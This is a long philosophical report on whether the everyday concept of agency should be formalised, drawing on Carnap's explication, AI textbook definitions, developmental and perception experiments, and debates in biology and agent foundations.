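# Whether the everyday concept of agency should be formalised, and how agency relates to autonomy, goals, rationality and intelligence

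## The question and the terms it uses

An agent is something that acts, and agency is the capacity to act. On almost any view, a person is an agent and a falling rock is not. People disagree about many of the cases in between. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room gets cold. A bacterium swims towards food. An ant colony settles on a short route to food, though no ant planned it. A chess program beats the people who wrote it. A corporation signs contracts, owns buildings and can be sued for its debts. These seven cases recur throughout the report.

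Researchers disagree about which things count as agents. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), lists plants, single-celled organisms, robots, social groups and institutions among the disputed candidates. Chai and Railton, in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), grant minimal agency even to a motion-sensitive light switch, because it starts a fixed response to a stimulus. They also call a sponge larva a modest kind of agent, since it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor itself. They deny agency to a grain of sand in a current, even if it moves in a similar pattern.

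An observer has to decide what to look at in the ant colony before judging whether it is an agent. According to *A phylogeny of agents*, the boundaries observers draw and the goals they attribute determine what type of agency they find. Even the rock might count as an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a very broad sense in which anything that changes something else acts on it, as a rock does when it breaks a window. Ferrero finds such characterisations too broad, since they would also include the sun when it causes sunburn and vinegar when it curdles milk.

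### The everyday concept and what it means to formalise it

The concept behind these verdicts is a folk concept, which people use without training or definition. Ferrero describes it as a contrast between doings and mere happenings. Getting up after a fall is something a person does, while being knocked over by a gust of wind just happens to them. The contrast matters in practice. It would be a mistake to dodge a chasing dog as if it were a flying ball, or to demand that the dog justify the chase, though a human pursuer does owe an explanation. Steward, in *Animal Agency*, draws on developmental psychology to argue that children acquire a basic concept of agency very early and naturally, and that saying what an agent is therefore cannot be merely a matter of choosing among stipulated definitions. The concept still has borderline cases, and Ferrero's examples include a sneeze, children's laughter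 at a clown and behaviour in the grip of a compulsion.

Formalisation replaces an informal concept with a mathematical or otherwise exact definition. The verdict on a new case then follows from the definition and the facts rather than from the intuition of whoever is judging. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) illustrates how much work this takes. Biehl starts from a toy universe, a set of variables whose values at each step depend, with fixed probabilities, on their values at the previous step (a multivariate Markov chain). The same laws hold everywhere in this universe, and the problem is to say which parts of it are agents. Biehl takes from earlier literature the idea that agents are entities that act, perceive and pursue goals, then tries to define each of these components using only the variables.

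An entity, on his proposal, is a pattern spread over space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. To test a pattern x, one cuts it into blocks and compares the probability of the whole with the probability it would have if the blocks occurred independently:

log [ p(x) / (p(block 1) × p(block 2) × …) ]

One repeats this for every possible way of cutting and takes the lowest score. Living organisms plausibly score well, because partial organisms are much rarer than whole ones. So do soap bubbles, which Biehl does not regard as agents, so he needs the further conditions. A large share of the mathematics is spent on defining what counts as a "thing" in "a thing that acts". The thesis then defines action and perception, but not the pursuit of goals.

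### Describing, explicating, replacing

A definition can aim to describe how people use a word, to improve on the concept behind the word, or to replace that concept with another. Each aim has its own standard of success, so critics can easily attack a definition by a standard its author never accepted.

A descriptive definition is meant to fit existing usage, so lack of fit is an objection to it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) explains. But there are different degrees of fit. "The first President of the United States" picks out only George Washington, although someone else could have been the first to hold the office, so the definition has no actual counterexamples but many possible ones. On a widely held view, "Water is H2O" has no possible counterexamples, but it does not give the sense of the word "water", which people understood long before they knew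 any chemistry. Someone who offers a descriptive definition of "agent" should therefore say which degree of fit they are aiming for. Stipulative definitions, by contrast, assign a meaning without having to fit existing usage. If a writer stipulates that a "raimex" is a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, facts about English cannot show that the definition is wrong.

Explication falls between description and stipulation. It is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's name for replacing a vague concept with an exact one that is similar enough to it and more useful. Carnap gave his fullest account of it in 1950. *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on him, lists four criteria for the new concept, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The concept should be similar to the old one, preserving the uses that motivated the exercise. It should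 be exact, which often means that it belongs to a logical or mathematical language. It should also be fruitful, so that scientists or philosophers can use it to state laws or connect it to theories that already work. Simplicity comes last, as a way to choose among candidates that satisfy the other three criteria.

The criteria can conflict, and similarity is often the one sacrificed. Whales had been clear cases of the everyday concept of fish, but biologists stopped counting them as fish because the narrower category was more useful for research. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the example of "planet". The new definition excludes Pluto but includes the other eight planets, and it keeps much of the older usage while being far clearer.

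Carnap's main example may be more instructive for agency, because in it one everyday word turned out to cover two exact concepts. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. Write P(H) for the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence and P(H | E) for its probability given the evidence. Evidence confirms the hypothesis absolutely when P(H | E) is above a fixed threshold, say 0.9. It confirms the hypothesis incrementally when P(H | E) is greater than P(H). A test result that raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.001 to 0.05 gives incremental confirmation without absolute confirmation, and a result that lowers a probability from 0.99 to 0.95 does the reverse. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible-looking principles about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap attributed this absurd result to mixing the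 two concepts, since some of the principles are true of absolute confirmation and others of incremental confirmation.

Peter Strawson objected to explication because he thought that replacing a vague concept with an exact one was "to change the subject", not to solve a philosophical problem. Carnap replied that the vagueness of ordinary language had often produced the problem in the first place, so losing the original wording was no loss. He also thought that one vague concept could have several explications for different purposes, and on his approach there is no fact about which is correct. Anyone who offers an exact definition of agency can expect a version of Strawson's objection.

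A theorist who replaces the concept altogether sets the old one aside, at least for the task at hand, and designs another that need not be similar to it. Chalmers, in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, distinguishes fixing an old concept from designing a new one, and treats the choice between keeping the old word and coining another as a separate matter. A technical paper can therefore still contain the word "agent" when it no longer uses the everyday concept.

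Suppose a definition counts the thermostat as an agent. If the definition is meant to describe English, a refusal by competent speakers to call the thermostat an agent counts against it. If it is meant as an explication, it may be acceptable, provided that it preserves most of the central cases and is useful in some theory. If it is meant as a replacement, it only has to be useful, and speakers' reluctance is no evidence against it.

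### Natural kinds, ontologies, policies and utility functions

A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is divided, not only the interests of the people classifying it. Gold is a standard example, since chemists learned what samples of gold have in common by studying the metal, not the word. Weeds are not a natural kind, because a plant is a weed only if a gardener does not want it there. *Agency is not a natural kind* groups agency with weeds and money, but it applies a demanding standard that also excludes temperature and species. A commenter on the essay preferred a looser standard, taken from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, under which a concept that is useful in a science can count as a natural kind. Agency might meet that standard quite easily, so a claim that agency is or is not a natural kind is hard to assess unless the writer states the standard used.

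An ontology lists the kinds of thing that exist according to a theory and the relations between them. The ontology of chess contains pieces, squares, players and legal moves. A physicist's ontology for the same game contains particles and fields, and a player would have to be some arrangement of those. Similarly, in Biehl's toy universe, variables and probabilities are basic, and agents, if there are any, are patterns in them.

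A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It completely describes what a system does, but not why the system does it. The thermostat's policy might be to turn the heating on with probability 1 below 19 degrees and off with probability 1 otherwise. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each, whatever the opponent did last time, is also following a policy.

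A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For a chess program the numbers might be 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. When the outcome is uncertain, the expected utility is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability. A risky line of play that wins 60 per cent of the time and otherwise loses has an expected utility of 0.6, which is better than the 0.5 of a certain draw. Inferring utilities from behaviour is harder. A contributor to *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations*, an online discussion among researchers and interested amateurs, points out that many utility functions fit human behaviour equally well. One reason is that scaling all the numbers up equally doesn't change which choice is best, so the chess program would choose the same moves if a win counted 100, a draw 50 and a loss 0.

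### Why researchers want a definition, and two they already have

Agent foundations is a field of mostly theoretical research into what agents are and how they reason and choose. According to the same online discussion, researchers have usually started with highly idealised agents and gradually made them more realistic. Much of the motive comes from worries about advanced AI. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an analysis of existential risk from AI, describes scenarios that range from catastrophe as the default outcome to AI systems that are more like tools than risky agents. People who disagree about which scenario to expect need some account of what separates an agent from a tool. If they hope to prove anything about agents, they also need an exact definition of which things count as agents. Biehl has a motive that does not depend on AI. If the laws of physics determine everything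 that happens, it is puzzling how anything in the universe could make something happen, yet a volume of space with a human in it does seem to differ from one without.

The standard philosophical account of agency grew out of work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. On this account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a being has agency if and only if it can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Unintended doings also count as exercises of agency, but only derivatively. Someone who unintentionally alerts a burglar by turning on a light exercises agency in alerting the burglar, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". Davidson added a causal theory, on which an event is an intentional action when the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief about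 how to satisfy it, cause it in the right way. The condition "in the right way" excludes cases like Davidson's own example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a companion on the rope, and is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause him to loosen his grip, but he does not do so intentionally.

How much this account excludes depends on what it takes to have a belief or a desire. Davidson thought it takes language, so on his view only human beings are agents. Others are more lenient. Under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, for example, we attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. Some philosophers keep the standard account as a theory of one important kind of agency and also recognise simpler kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes involuntary behaviour, goal-directed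 activity such as a spider's, intentional action, and the autonomous action of self-conscious human beings.

Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), quotes the best-known AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts from an environment and perform actions. Each agent implements a function from sequences of percepts to actions, and the definition does not require it to have reasons, beliefs or intentions. Wong objects that the textbook does not defend the premise that artificial systems are agents. He also says philosophers tend to conflate the question of whether a system is an agent at all with the question of which parts of its behaviour are its own actions. Raising a hand in greeting is an action, for example, but a hand rising because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain is not. Philosophers have worked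 almost entirely on telling actions from other behaviour, because they took healthy adult humans as their examples and nobody doubted that those were agents. Whether a bacterium or a chess program is an agent is in doubt.

On both the textbook definition and the standard philosophical account, a person is an agent and a rock is not, provided gravity doesn't count as a percept. A thermostat and a bacterium are agents by the textbook definition; the thermostat, for example, takes in temperature readings and outputs a switch position. Neither qualifies on the standard account unless someone can make a case that it has beliefs and desires. A chess program meets the textbook definition by design, but philosophers argue about whether it moves a bishop *for a reason*. Corporations and ant colonies are hard to classify on either account. To apply the textbook definition, someone must first say where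 the system ends and its environment begins, since percepts depend on that boundary. On the standard account, it is not obvious what an intention would be if it belonged to a whole colony and to no single ant.

### The two questions

One question is whether the everyday concept of agency is the right thing to formalise. Some writers think it is not, arguing that the concept developed as a way to predict animals and other people. This question comes before any choice between definitions, because the answer affects whether resembling the everyday concept counts in a definition's favour.

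The other question is how agency relates to autonomy, goals, rationality and intelligence. Chai and Railton include goal-directedness and autonomy among the seven capacities they use to profile an agent, and they argue that intelligence could only have evolved together with agency. The commenter who raised Quine's standard against *Agency is not a natural kind* also objected that its criticisms of utility maximisation apply to rationality rather than agency. The essay's author largely agreed, but suspected that many people tacitly assume agents will inevitably seek to become rational. Healthy adult humans have a fair measure of all five properties, so it is hard to tell from them which properties depend on which. The thermostat, the bacterium, the colony, the program and the corporation may have some without the others.

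## How people recognise agents

People recognise agents without using a definition. They respond to cues, mostly in how a thing moves, and then infer what it is trying to do. Keeping a formal definition close to the everyday concept requires knowing what these cues and inferences are.

### What movement conveys

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film about two and a half minutes long in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. In their first experiment, 34 undergraduate women watched the film twice and wrote down what happened in it. One of them described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though near the end she called the large triangle "he". All the others described living beings, usually people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story, often about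 two men fighting over a woman.

In the second experiment, Heider and Simmel told 36 other women to treat the figures as people and asked them questions. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, a bully or something similar, and 33 said that the disc went into the "house" for protection or to get away from the fight. Heider and Simmel traced these interpretations to details of the motion. Sudden impacts looked like blows. The small triangle and the disc seemed to be allies because they often moved together and left together. Viewers always saw the figures as moving the door rather than being moved by it.

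A third group of 44 watched the film backwards, and all but two again described human actions. Their stories varied much more, from a prisoner escaping an executioner to parents quarrelling over a child. This result is weaker than the first, since these viewers were asked what kind of *person* each figure was. None of the experiments can show how little movement is enough for people to see agents, because the film included a fight and a chase, and no group watched the same shapes drifting aimlessly.

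Later research has at least shown that people's tendency to see social meaning in moving shapes is not peculiar to one old film. For *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, researchers made 32 new films with various social plots and showed them to 66 people. *When shapes are more than shapes* (2023), a review of this research, reports that newer films of 13 to 23 seconds can convey rich stories that go well beyond conflict.

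*Agent tracking* (2014) interprets Heider and Simmel's 1944 results as a tendency to see certain patterns of movement as agency even when the viewer does not think an agent is there. One of Heider and Simmel's students joked about "lovers in the two-dimensional world", but she would presumably have denied that a disc can be in love. A descriptive definition of agency should fit what she would say on reflection, not her first impression of the film.

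### From a path to a goal

Infants also see more than motion in moving shapes. In 1995 György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed twelve-month-olds an animation of a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a large circle, repeating it until the infants lost interest. They then removed the barrier and showed the small circle either making its usual jump or going straight to the large circle. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect, and they looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and the straight path was new. A control group did not look longer at the jump. Those infants had first watched the same jumps with the barrier out of the way, so the jumping had never served a purpose.

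The infants seem to have expected the circle to reach its goal by an efficient route, and to have worked out which route was efficient once the barrier was gone. Gergely and Csibra think an infant could do this by representing the goal, the action and the physical obstacles, without any idea of beliefs or desires. If they are right, the earliest concept of agency is closer to goal-directed movement than to the intentional action of the standard philosophical account.

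By the age of five, children reason about people's beliefs and desires, and they assume that people plan their actions to get the most benefit for the least effort. Liu and Spelke (2016) asked whether infants' earliest understanding of agents already rests on a similar assumption, and their results suggest that infants expect agents to limit their effort.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the expectation of efficiency into a mathematical model. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer has the opposite problem, because the actions are visible and the goal is not. Inverse planning solves it with Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

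P(goal | path, surroundings) ∝ P(path | goal, surroundings) × P(goal)

The second-to-last term is the probability that an imagined planner with the goal would take this path. The last term is how likely the goal seemed beforehand.

Suppose a woman gets up from a desk and is equally likely to be heading for the kettle on her left or the door on her right. Each step she takes goes towards her goal with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. She takes three steps to the left. The probability of this is 0.8³ = 0.512 if she wants the kettle and 0.2³ = 0.008 if she wants the door. The probability that she wants the kettle is therefore 0.512 / 0.520, or about 98 per cent.

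The figure of 0.8 reflects the assumption that people plan only approximately rationally. With a figure of 1, a single stray step would permanently rule out a goal. The inference also depends on the surroundings. If a filing cabinet blocks the way to the kettle, a step to the right may be the start of the shortest route round it, in which case it is no longer evidence against the kettle being the goal. The infants' surprise fits the same pattern, since a jump is a probable way of reaching the large circle only when there is a barrier.

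The model has passed some tests. In *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding* (2005), the same three researchers showed that an early version could account qualitatively for several inferences that infants make and fit adults' numerical predictions in a new experiment. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* tested several versions against judgements that people made during a movement and afterwards. In *Help or Hinder* (2009), Ullman, Baker and colleagues extended the approach to social goals, such as helping someone up a hill or getting in their way. With that extension, inverse planning can describe at least part of what Heider and Simmel's viewers did when they decided that the small triangle was helping the disc.

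A good fit shows that people's judgements agree with the model's output, but not that their brains carry out this calculation, and these experiments used very simple worlds. The model also assumes that the thing on the screen is an agent and infers only which goal it has. One could add the hypothesis that the thing has no goal and moves at random. In the kettle example, a random walker would take the three steps with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, so the path is about four times as likely to come from a kettle-seeker as from a random walker. Some formal definitions of agency are based on comparisons of this kind.

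### Agency and experience in surveys

When people are asked directly about minds, they consider much more than goals. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters, including a fetus, an infant, an adult woman, a frog, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot. In most surveys, the respondent compared the characters two at a time on one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or planning. Gray and colleagues then looked for capacities that produced similar rankings of the characters.

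Two groups of capacities accounted for nearly all the variation. The larger, Experience, explained 88 per cent of it and included hunger, fear, pain, desire and consciousness. The other, Agency, explained 8 per cent and included self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought. Respondents gave God a lot of Agency and little Experience. They tended to think that characters with more Agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for Experience), and that harming characters with more Experience would be more painful for the respondents themselves (0.85, against 0.26 for Agency).

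This sense of "agency" is much more demanding than anything an infant could attribute to a jumping circle. It includes morality but not desire, which was grouped under Experience. A spider hunting a fly has a goal, but it would presumably score low on this kind of Agency.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argue in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* that the two-way split depends on how Gray and colleagues asked their questions. Gray's respondents compared many characters on a single capacity, so the results describe how people rank beings. To find out which capacities people think belong together, Weisman and colleagues asked each respondent to judge the same character on 40 capacities. In their first study, 200 US adults judged a beetle and 205 judged a robot. Across four studies, the capacities fell into three groups, which they named body, heart and mind.

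Agency was not one of the groups. Working towards a goal and making choices fell mainly under mind, self-restraint under heart and, oddly, free will under body. Weisman and colleagues suspect that respondents took "free will" to mean starting to move without an outside cause. Having intentions was spread over all three groups. When Weisman's team used Gray's method, they found Gray's two dimensions again. So both results seem sound as answers to different questions, but neither gives much reason to think that ordinary people have a single concept of agency. The word "agency" may cover several concepts, as Carnap found with "confirmation".

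### Byrnes on surprise

In *The Active Self*, part of a series on how people picture their own minds, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes an explanation of why some things seem animate. He assumes that the brain's cortex is always learning to predict the next sensory input. A rock soon stops being surprising to someone who turns it over in their hands. Nobody can predict the individual specks in television static, but nobody needs to, and attention wanders off them. A live mouse keeps attracting attention, and nobody can predict its movements in detail. The best the brain can do is learn how mice typically behave and expect to keep being a little surprised.

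Byrnes thinks the brain treats this expectation of surprise as a property of the mouse, which he calls "vitalistic force". He compares this to the way people call a joke funny or a film scary, as though their own reaction were part of the thing. A complicated clockwork device may also keep surprising someone who has never seen inside it, but it doesn't seem alive to them because they attribute the surprise to their own ignorance. The mouse's unpredictability, however, seems to be part of what a mouse is. Byrnes thinks this difference doesn't correspond to anything in the world. A worm is also a mechanism with an enormous number of tiny parts, and he finds that it stops feeling animate when he pictures it that way.

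He adds a second intuition, "wanting", which applies when people cannot predict what something will do but can predict the outcome. Someone watching a friend drink coffee cannot predict each hand movement but would bet on the coffee being drunk. Similarly, a weak player cannot guess the chess program's next move but can be fairly sure of losing to it. A thermostat's actions are as predictable as their results, which may be why so few people see it as an agent.

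This account is a hypothesis, supported by everyday examples, introspection and a general theory of how the cortex learns. Byrnes reports no experiment that tests it in that essay or in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, the last of the series, which he revised in July 2026. The infant studies fit part of it, since infants do seem to expect a particular outcome. But they also expect a particular route, and in inverse planning a goal becomes more credible the better it predicts the path. Byrnes instead treats an unpredictable path as the mark of an agent. The two views may be compatible, because a goal can narrow down the likely paths without fixing every movement, but they imply different choices about what to measure.

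An experimenter could show viewers shapes that always reach the same place, vary how predictable their routes are, and ask which look alive. Another test would be to show the same film repeatedly. If viewers know every move in Heider and Simmel's film and the large triangle still looks like a bully to them, the impression can't depend on being surprised at that moment. Byrnes's theory can accommodate that result, since he separates the property people attribute from the feeling that gave rise to it. But the theory allows both surprise without animation (the clockwork) and animation without surprise (the familiar film), so it will be hard to refute unless it says more about when each will occur.

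### Do people notice animals first?

The best-known experimental case that people's ability to recognise agents originated in watching animals concerns attention. In *Category-specific attention for animals reflects ancestral priorities, not expertise*, New, Cosmides and Tooby (2007) argue that natural selection gave people a visual system that keeps checking on animals and other people, because for a forager these were the most important things that could change from one moment to the next. They alternated two versions of a photograph that differed in one object, showing students each version for a quarter of a second with a blank screen in between. People are surprisingly bad at spotting such differences, and the faster they spot one, the more attention they were presumably paying to the object.

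In the first experiment, 30 students detected 90 per cent of changes to people and animals, in an average of 3.0 seconds, but only 65 per cent of changes to plants and artefacts, in 4.8 seconds. A later experiment with 38 students included vehicles, which were a good comparison because modern students' lives depend more on noticing cars than on noticing elephants. The students detected 90.6 per cent of changes to people and animals and 63.5 per cent of changes to vehicles, and were about a second faster for people and animals. It made no difference whether the people and animals were moving or still. When New and colleagues turned the photographs from the earlier experiments upside down or blurred them, the speed advantage disappeared, so they concluded that it depended on recognising the object as an animal.

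Hagen and Laeng (2016), in *The Change Detection Advantage for Animals*, expected to confirm this but came to doubt it. When they repeated the vehicle experiment with the original photographs, they got the original result: viewers took 2.66 seconds to notice changes to animals and 4.24 seconds for artefacts. They then replaced each animal with an artefact in the same spot, such as a pram for a dog or an anchor for a fish. Viewers found these artefacts in 2.72 seconds, almost as fast as the animals. Something about the scenes made *any* change in those places easy to see. Hagen and Laeng point out that photographers tend to place whatever interests them against an uncluttered background.

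Two further results count against the original explanation. Before using the original photographs, Hagen and Laeng tested artificial scenes with matched objects. Participants found animals faster in one set, but when Hagen and Laeng swapped the animal and artefact targets, participants found the artefacts faster. Turning the larger set of photographs upside down or blurring them also left most of the animal advantage in place. Hagen and Laeng did not set out to examine the advantage for people, and they couldn't replace many of the original artefacts with animals, because an animal the size of a silo, for example, would look unrealistic. Even so, theirs is the better-controlled experiment, and it removes most of the support that change detection gave to the idea.

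Other methods have given mixed results. In *Chasing Animals With Split Attention* (2018), people tracked several moving targets at once. Most of the experiments showed no advantage for animals, and the effects that did appear were much smaller than New and colleagues had planned for. In *Animate monitoring is not uniform* (2023), people searching a display found mammals faster than they found other animals, but they did not find those other animals significantly faster than inanimate objects. Birds and insects also move themselves, so a general detector of self-moving things should have picked them out too.

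Other evidence does support a bias towards animals. According to *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* (2012), people can start moving their eyes towards an animal within 120 to 130 milliseconds, and they make fast, mistaken glances at animals when told to look at vehicles. *Animals Do Not Induce or Reduce Attentional Blinking* (2017) reports that people identify animals more accurately in a rapid stream of pictures, but that animals do not affect the brief lapse of attention that usually follows a first target. People may well have some bias towards animals, or at least mammals, but it looks smaller and less consistent than New and colleagues thought.

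### False alarms

A related proposal is that people evolved an over-sensitive agency detector, which makes them see agents where there are none. The usual argument is that missing a real agent can be much worse than imagining one. Running from a rustle caused by the wind wastes a little effort, while ignoring a leopard can be fatal. If missing a leopard is 100 times as bad as fleeing needlessly, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a leopard is above 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent.

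But the calculation is about when to run, and a person can run at a 1 per cent chance of an agent while remaining 99 per cent sure that it was the wind. Cautious behaviour therefore need not involve false beliefs about agents. Heider and Simmel's film is also poor evidence for the detector, because its makers arranged the motion to resemble a fight and nobody mistook cardboard for a person. The mistaken glances at animals are better evidence because they are real errors in the predicted direction, although each picture did contain a real animal. A higher rate of reports of agents when none is present, especially under threat, would be stronger evidence.

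Macrine (2026) notes in *The Embodied Hijack* that people say language models know, want or decide things, and keep saying so even when they know the systems have no inner life. She argues that a misfiring agent detector could explain the immediate impression, but not why it lasts. In her account, fluent conversation and timely replies came only from living, vulnerable, self-maintaining beings throughout human evolution, so people could reasonably infer such a being from them until programs began producing them too.

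Macrine predicts that people's responses will follow a program's signals whatever they believe about the program. Experiments could test this prediction. It concerns language, whereas the older work was almost all about movement, and it suggests that people can apply the everyday concept of agency in response to quite different cues. Whether the cues mislead people depends on which meaning of agency is used. A language model is not an agent if agents must be living things that maintain themselves, but it is one under Russell and Norvig's textbook definition, which requires only that an agent receive inputs and produce outputs.

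### Animals, other people or oneself

Even a strong bias towards looking at animals would not show that animals shaped the concept of agency, because people still have to interpret what they look at. The data of New and colleagues also do not favour animals over people. Their students were no faster at detecting changes to people than to animals, but they were more accurate with people in two of the three main experiments. Patients with brain damage can lose knowledge of animals while keeping knowledge of artefacts, or the reverse, so the brain seems to handle the two somewhat differently, but researchers dispute whether evolution or experience is responsible.

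A plausible rival view is that the concept of agency comes mainly from modelling other people. Nearly all of Heider and Simmel's first group saw people in the film, and only two saw animals. This isn't decisive, because students asked what happened in a film are likely to describe it as a story about people. Most infants also see people far more than animals in their first year, so by twelve months they could have learned from their families that agents take efficient routes. The Gergely and Csibra experiments can't distinguish this learning from an inborn expectation.

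People might also use their own experience of wanting and deciding as a template for other minds. Inverse planning fits this view, since an observer could apply their own planning abilities to someone else's goal and see what results. But it would work just as well with a separate model of how other people plan, so the success of the mathematics doesn't show which method people use. Byrnes suggests instead that toddlers first learn about vitalistic force and wanting from people and animals, then notice that their own thoughts are also hard to predict and tend towards certain results, and so conclude that something inside them wants.

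The claim that animals in particular shaped the concept of agency has little direct support, and its most specific evidence, New and colleagues' experiments, has not held up well. The broader claim, that people use the concept to predict other people and animals, is much easier to defend, because inferring goals from movement helps people make such predictions and infants can do it before they talk. But how people use the concept now is weak evidence of how it originated. Critics of formalisation usually need only the broader claim, and their argument then depends on whether a concept that is useful for predicting people and animals is also useful for bacteria, corporations or programs.

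## The argument against formalising the everyday concept

No single author sets out the whole argument against formalising the everyday concept of agency. Parts of it appear in an online essay, a dispute among biologists and a sociological paper on AI. A fairly complete version would be:

1. People use the everyday concept mainly to predict animals and other people, and it works well for that.
2. In animals and people, several features nearly always occur together: a body, senses, self-maintenance, fairly stable wants and the ability to learn.
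3. The concept is useful because someone who notices one or two of these features can infer the rest.
4. In other things, such as programs and corporations, the features come apart.
5. An exact definition meant to cover everything must therefore either pick some of the features, which would be arbitrary, or keep them all together, which would carry over inferences that fail outside animals and people.
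6. So nobody should expect an exact version of the everyday concept to be a good general theory of agents.

*Agency is not a natural kind* states the first premise, saying that agents in the ordinary sense are "like us", so people can predict them by asking what they themselves would do in the same position. It also states part of the fifth, warning that a description suited to dealings between humans may mislead when applied to AI. *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025) similarly claims that agency is a psychological concept that loses its meaning when applied to bacteria. The second and third premises are reconstructions, as is the fifth premise's choice between an arbitrary definition and a misleading one. Without these additions the argument has a gap, because a concept that works for animals might work just as well for everything else.

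The fourth premise is easy to support. A thermostat has a body, a sensor and, loosely speaking, a stable want, but it doesn't learn or maintain itself. A corporation can learn but has no single body.

If a definition is a list of one or more required features taken from the five, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible definitions. A dog satisfies all of them. A bacterium that has every feature except learning satisfies 15, and the thermostat, with three features, satisfies 2³ − 1 = 7. Even a rock satisfies the definition that requires only a body. People are surest about dogs and healthy adults, but these cases don't help in choosing a definition because they satisfy all 31.

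The argument is weakest where it calls the choice of definition arbitrary, because the choice is arbitrary only if nothing besides the everyday concept guides it. A biologist studying how organisms stay alive has a good reason to require self-maintenance, and an engineer designing control systems has a good reason not to. Carnap would have accepted a separate explication for each of them. So the fifth premise counts against a single definition for all purposes, but not against several definitions, each with a stated purpose.

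### What the argument might show

The conclusion in line 6 could mean that no exact definition of agency exists, that one exists but explains little, or that one exists but misleads the people who use it. Critics don't always say which they mean.

The claim that no definition exists is literally false, since anyone can stipulate one and Russell and Norvig's textbook contains one. A more careful claim, that no exact definition matches competent speakers' judgments in every case, is probably true. But the same is true of most everyday words, and it is a problem only for someone who wants a descriptive definition.

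A critic can show that a definition explains little by comparing what researchers can predict or explain with it and without it. Showing that it misleads requires a false conclusion that somebody reached by relying on it. A definition can have either fault without the other. One that counts anything with inputs and outputs as an agent explains very little, but it need not give anyone a false belief. Treating a company as one person with stable wants explains a lot of its conduct, but misleads badly when the board splits.

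### The comparison with personal identity

*Agency is not a natural kind* accepts that agency is one of the most useful concepts people have for making predictions. Its main argument is that the concept misleads theorists when they treat agents as a fundamentally different kind of thing from everything else. According to the essay, they then tend to assume that a "real" agent maximises a utility function, and to see the muddled behaviour of actual people and AI systems as a defective version of this ideal.

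In the comments, the author says that the idea came from Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. On Parfit's view, whether someone is the same person as before depends on other facts and is not a separate fact about the world. These other facts are mainly about how far memories, intentions and character carry over from one time to another, which Parfit called Relation R. His best-known case is a person who divides into two people, each of whom remembers the earlier life equally well. Someone who knew everything about the two people could still ask which one was the original, but there would be no further fact to discover.

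According to the essay, questions about agency work the same way. People who ask whether a program is an agent really want to know how it makes decisions and acts on them, and "agent" is a convenient summary of the answer. This seems right for the thermostat. Everyone knows how it works, and people who disagree about whether it is an agent don't expect an experiment to settle it.

But the comparison is less damaging to formalisation than it looks. Division is a problem for personal identity because one person cannot be identical to two different people. No similar rule prevents agency from coming in degrees. Parfit also kept theorising after he rejected identity as the thing that matters, and replaced it with a better-defined relation that does come in degrees. Someone who follows his example would look for the facts that "agent" summarises and try to state them exactly.

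The essay also gives no example of an exact definition of agency leading a researcher to a false prediction about a real system. Its main target, utility maximisation, is an ideal of rationality, not a definition of agency. One commenter noted that the textbook, ethical, financial and psychological senses of "agent" do not seem to share a single concept, so a thing can be an agent in one sense but not in another. The author agreed that the worrying assumptions would probably not arise if people always specified which sense they meant. If so, defining "agent" more carefully would help people avoid being misled.

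### Whether agency does any work in biology

DiFrisco and Gawne argue that agency explains little. They criticise a group of biologists and philosophers whom they describe as holding that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. A central example is a 2021 paper in which Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh propose that studying how organisms respond to their conditions will help biologists understand inheritance and the origin of new complex traits.

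DiFrisco and Gawne ask where the goals come from. If an organism's goals are just the outcomes that natural selection has favoured, then "agency" is another name for adaptation, which biologists already study. If the goals are different, biologists need a way to detect them. A stem cell can't report its goals as a person can, and inferring them from whatever the cell ends up doing would make the explanation circular.

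One popular answer is to look for states that a system reaches from many starting points and returns to after disturbances, which is goal-directedness in the sense used here. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that multicellular organisms reliably reach death in this way, and that gravity reliably keeps many living things in contact with the ground. Neither death nor contact with the ground is plausibly a goal. But death may be easier to exclude than they suggest, because disabling the mechanisms that move a system towards a goal should make the goal harder to reach, and disabling an organism's regulatory mechanisms usually kills it sooner.

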